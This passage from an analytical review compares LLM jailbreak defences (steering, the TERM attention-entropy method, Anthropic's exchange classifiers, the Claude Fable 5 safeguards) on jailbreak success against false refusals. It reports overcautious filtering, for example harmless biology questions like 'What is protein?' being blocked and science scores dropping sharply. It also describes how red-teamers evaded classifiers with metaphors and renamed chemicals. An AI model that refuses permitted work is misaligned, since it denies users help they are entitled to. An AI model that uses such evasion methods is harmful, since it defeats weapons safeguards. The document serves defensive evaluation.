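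The actual drop was 28 points, so a uniform threshold shift explains only around half of it. Goyal and Daumé suggest a further cause. They plotted hidden states at the end of each prompt and found that harmful requests with a jailbreak prefix lay close to harmless ones. Steering that makes a model more willing to answer harmless prompts would then also affect disguised harmful ones. This evidence has the same weakness as the decision-boundary studies, because hidden states at the end of a prompt may only reflect the decision the model is about to make.

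Jailbreaks became more successful with steering in every case. Repairing a fault common to both errors should have made them less successful, so the result is closer to what a threshold shift predicts. The study did not put the jailbreak prefixes in front of harmless requests, so it can't show how well the steered models distinguished harmful from harmless requests with those prefixes. It also didn't test verse, archaic prose or dialect.

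Goyal and Daumé note that developers could tune the steering on jailbreak prompts, but warn that the protection might not extend to new attacks.

### TERM

The four vector methods push hidden states in the same direction whatever the prompt. Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TERM*, describe a defence that adapts to each prompt and uses no predefined direction. It monitors how widely the model spreads its attention. If the attention weights on K earlier tokens are p₁ to p_K and add up to 1, their normalised entropy is

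H = −(1 / log K) Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

H is 0 when all the attention is on one token and 1 when it is spread evenly. TERM measures H at one layer as the model reads the end of the prompt, which gives a baseline, and then tracks how far H rises above that baseline during the answer. Sustained rises increase a control signal C, which stays between 0 and 1. TERM then multiplies the layer's contribution to recent tokens by

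ω = max(−1, 1 − βC)

where β sets the strength of the intervention. When C is near 0, the layer works almost normally. A larger C weakens its contribution or reverses it.

Dang and colleagues suppose that a prompt's style, language and length add a fixed amount b to its attention entropy. Both the baseline and the later measurements would then contain b, so subtracting the baseline would remove it. The removal is exact only if style has the same effect during the prompt and the answer, which may not be true when a model reads a poem and replies in prose.

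The main results, averaged over seven jailbreak attacks and two sets of harmless requests, are below.

| Model | Jailbreaks that succeeded, without and with TERM | Harmless requests refused, without and with TERM |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.9%, 3.0% | 5.6%, 1.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.6%, 1.6% | 5.0%, 0.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.7%, 10.7% | 13.7%, 6.8% |

Successful jailbreaks and false refusals both fell in all three models, which a threshold shift could not achieve. In each of nine further models, jailbreaks succeeded less often on average, but false refusals rose in four of them. In Qwen3-14B, false refusals rose from 2.9% to 7.4% while successful jailbreaks fell from 27.3% to 20.9%. This counts as an improvement under the paper's combined score, which subtracts the false refusal rate from the defence rate.

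Removing the baseline from TERM, so that it no longer compared each prompt with itself, raised false refusals in Llama-3.1-8B from 1.4% to 77.8%, while the defence still stopped 93.7% of jailbreaks. The comparison is therefore essential to avoiding over-refusal. It is less clear whether it corrects for style, because the harmless prompts came from XSTest and OKTest, which don't test unusual registers.

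The seven attacks include a persona, ciphers, translation and nested scenarios. None is built around verse, archaic prose or dialect, and the researchers did not put harmless requests into any of the attack formats. TERM could have produced the same results without learning anything about harmless text in these forms.

It is also uncertain why attention entropy should indicate harm. To find suitable layers, the researchers tested how well entropy separated harmful requests from school maths problems, and some layers separated them almost perfectly. But the two groups also differ in topic, format and length. Dang and colleagues say the control signal is not a label of harmfulness, so the evidence for TERM comes from the error rates.

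### Redesigning Anthropic's classifiers

The system in *Constitutional Classifiers* has an input classifier and an output classifier. Both learn from synthetic examples based on a constitution, a set of rules about permitted and forbidden content. The developers also used large pools of harmless prompts and answers to limit false alarms.

People whom Anthropic paid to attack the system exploited the fact that it checked prompts and answers separately. Some had the model answer in metaphors or replace the names of chemicals with harmless ones, so the answer looked innocent to a classifier that checked it without the question. Cunningham and colleagues therefore switched to an exchange classifier, which checks both together. This is one of the few cases where developers changed a deployed defence partly because figurative language had defeated it.

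They compared the old design with three new ones. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that drew detailed answers to more than five of the test questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

| System | Production traffic flagged | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attack attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
| Exchange classifier | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
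| Two-stage exchange classifier | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Two-stage system with a probe | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

The paper's headline comparison, a fall in flagged traffic from 0.38% to 0.05%, overstates the effect of the redesign. The 0.38% comes from the original 2025 system, while Cunningham and colleagues' version of that design flagged 0.073%. Compared with their version, the final system flagged about a third less traffic and had roughly a quarter as many vulnerabilities per attempt. Both errors probably fell, but the sample is small, at 13 vulnerabilities against one, and the questions and payments changed between rounds of testing. The flag rate also includes correct flags, so it is only an upper limit on the share of traffic wrongly blocked.

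The final system improves discrimination partly by combining two scores. A linear probe reads the chat model's hidden states and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier. For that traffic, the final score is

z = 0.55 z(probe) + 0.45 z(classifier)

Combining scores helps when the two systems make different mistakes. Suppose both have the same d′ and the same spread, and their errors have a correlation of ρ. The average of the two scores then has a discrimination of

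d′ × √(2 / (1 + ρ))

The second score adds nothing if its correlation with the first, ρ, is 1, but raises d′ by about 15% if ρ is 0.5. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's scores were less correlated with a classifier's than two classifiers' scores were with each other, and that a probe and a classifier together resisted attacks better than either alone. On its own, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the classifiers did.

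The attackers could choose any style, including verse, so the low number of vulnerabilities is some evidence that style alone does not easily defeat this system, at least for questions about weapons. The flag rate is less informative about false alarms in unusual styles. If one in 10,000 messages were a harmless poem and the system blocked all of these poems, the overall flag rate would rise by only 0.01 percentage points.

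### The safeguards on Claude Fable 5

Anthropic accepted many more false alarms when it released Claude Fable 5, whose abilities in cybersecurity and biology it considered unusually dangerous. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes classifiers tuned to be cautious. When a classifier detected a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

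That figure is not directly comparable with the 0.05% above, because a session can contain many requests. If every session had 50 requests, each with an independent 0.1% chance of being flagged, about 5% of sessions would contain at least one flagged request. The new classifiers also covered many more topics.

They resisted attacks well. In tests by an outside partner, Fable 5 complied with none of the harmful single-message cybersecurity requests, whether or not the requests used one of 30 public jailbreak techniques. A public reward programme found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours of testing, though the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one.

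The safeguards made Fable 5 much less useful in the restricted subjects. In June 2026, even the question "What is protein?" triggered the switch to a weaker model, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the safeguards cut Fable 5's score on a test of graduate-level science from 93.18% to 55.56%.

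Unusual style isn't needed to explain these errors. "What is protein?" is a plainly worded question, and Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) confirms that the company deliberately blocked almost all biology queries at launch. Anthropic chose to release the model with a broad filter rather than delay it to improve the filter.

In August, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules to permit more harmless uses, described in detail, and retrained it. Switches to the weaker model on biology requests fell by about 85%. Anthropic illustrates the change as a moved boundary that blocks less of the harmless content, which resembles a threshold shift. But it also says that the classifier became better at distinguishing harmless from dual-use requests. It reports that the new version still generally catches harmful and dual-use requests but gives no rate, so it is unknown how much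 of the drop came from a threshold shift and how much from better discrimination.

Filters can also become stricter again. In June, an Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives as the company refined another set of classifiers to meet new threats. Those classifiers restrict help with developing advanced AI models. In its system card for the later Fable 5.1, Anthropic says it chose a wider safety margin because of the model's greater cybersecurity abilities. The safeguards still produced fewer false positives than Fable 5's had at launch, and Anthropic found no evidence of a jailbreak of critical severity. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that some users would see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session.

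System cards also show why the model and its classifiers need to be measured separately. Anthropic reports very low over-refusal for Fable 5 itself in the areas covered by its usage policy, even though the classifiers around it were blocking basic biology requests. For Opus 5, Anthropic reports a high rate of safe answers to harmful requests and one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. Yet Jordan found that an input classifier caused half of Opus 5's refusals on benchmark prompts.

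The two errors do not always improve together in the models either. On cybersecurity coding tests, Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones. These summaries do not separate requests by register, so an average over all harmless requests could miss a problem like Fable 5's refusals of questions about Iraqi Arabic.
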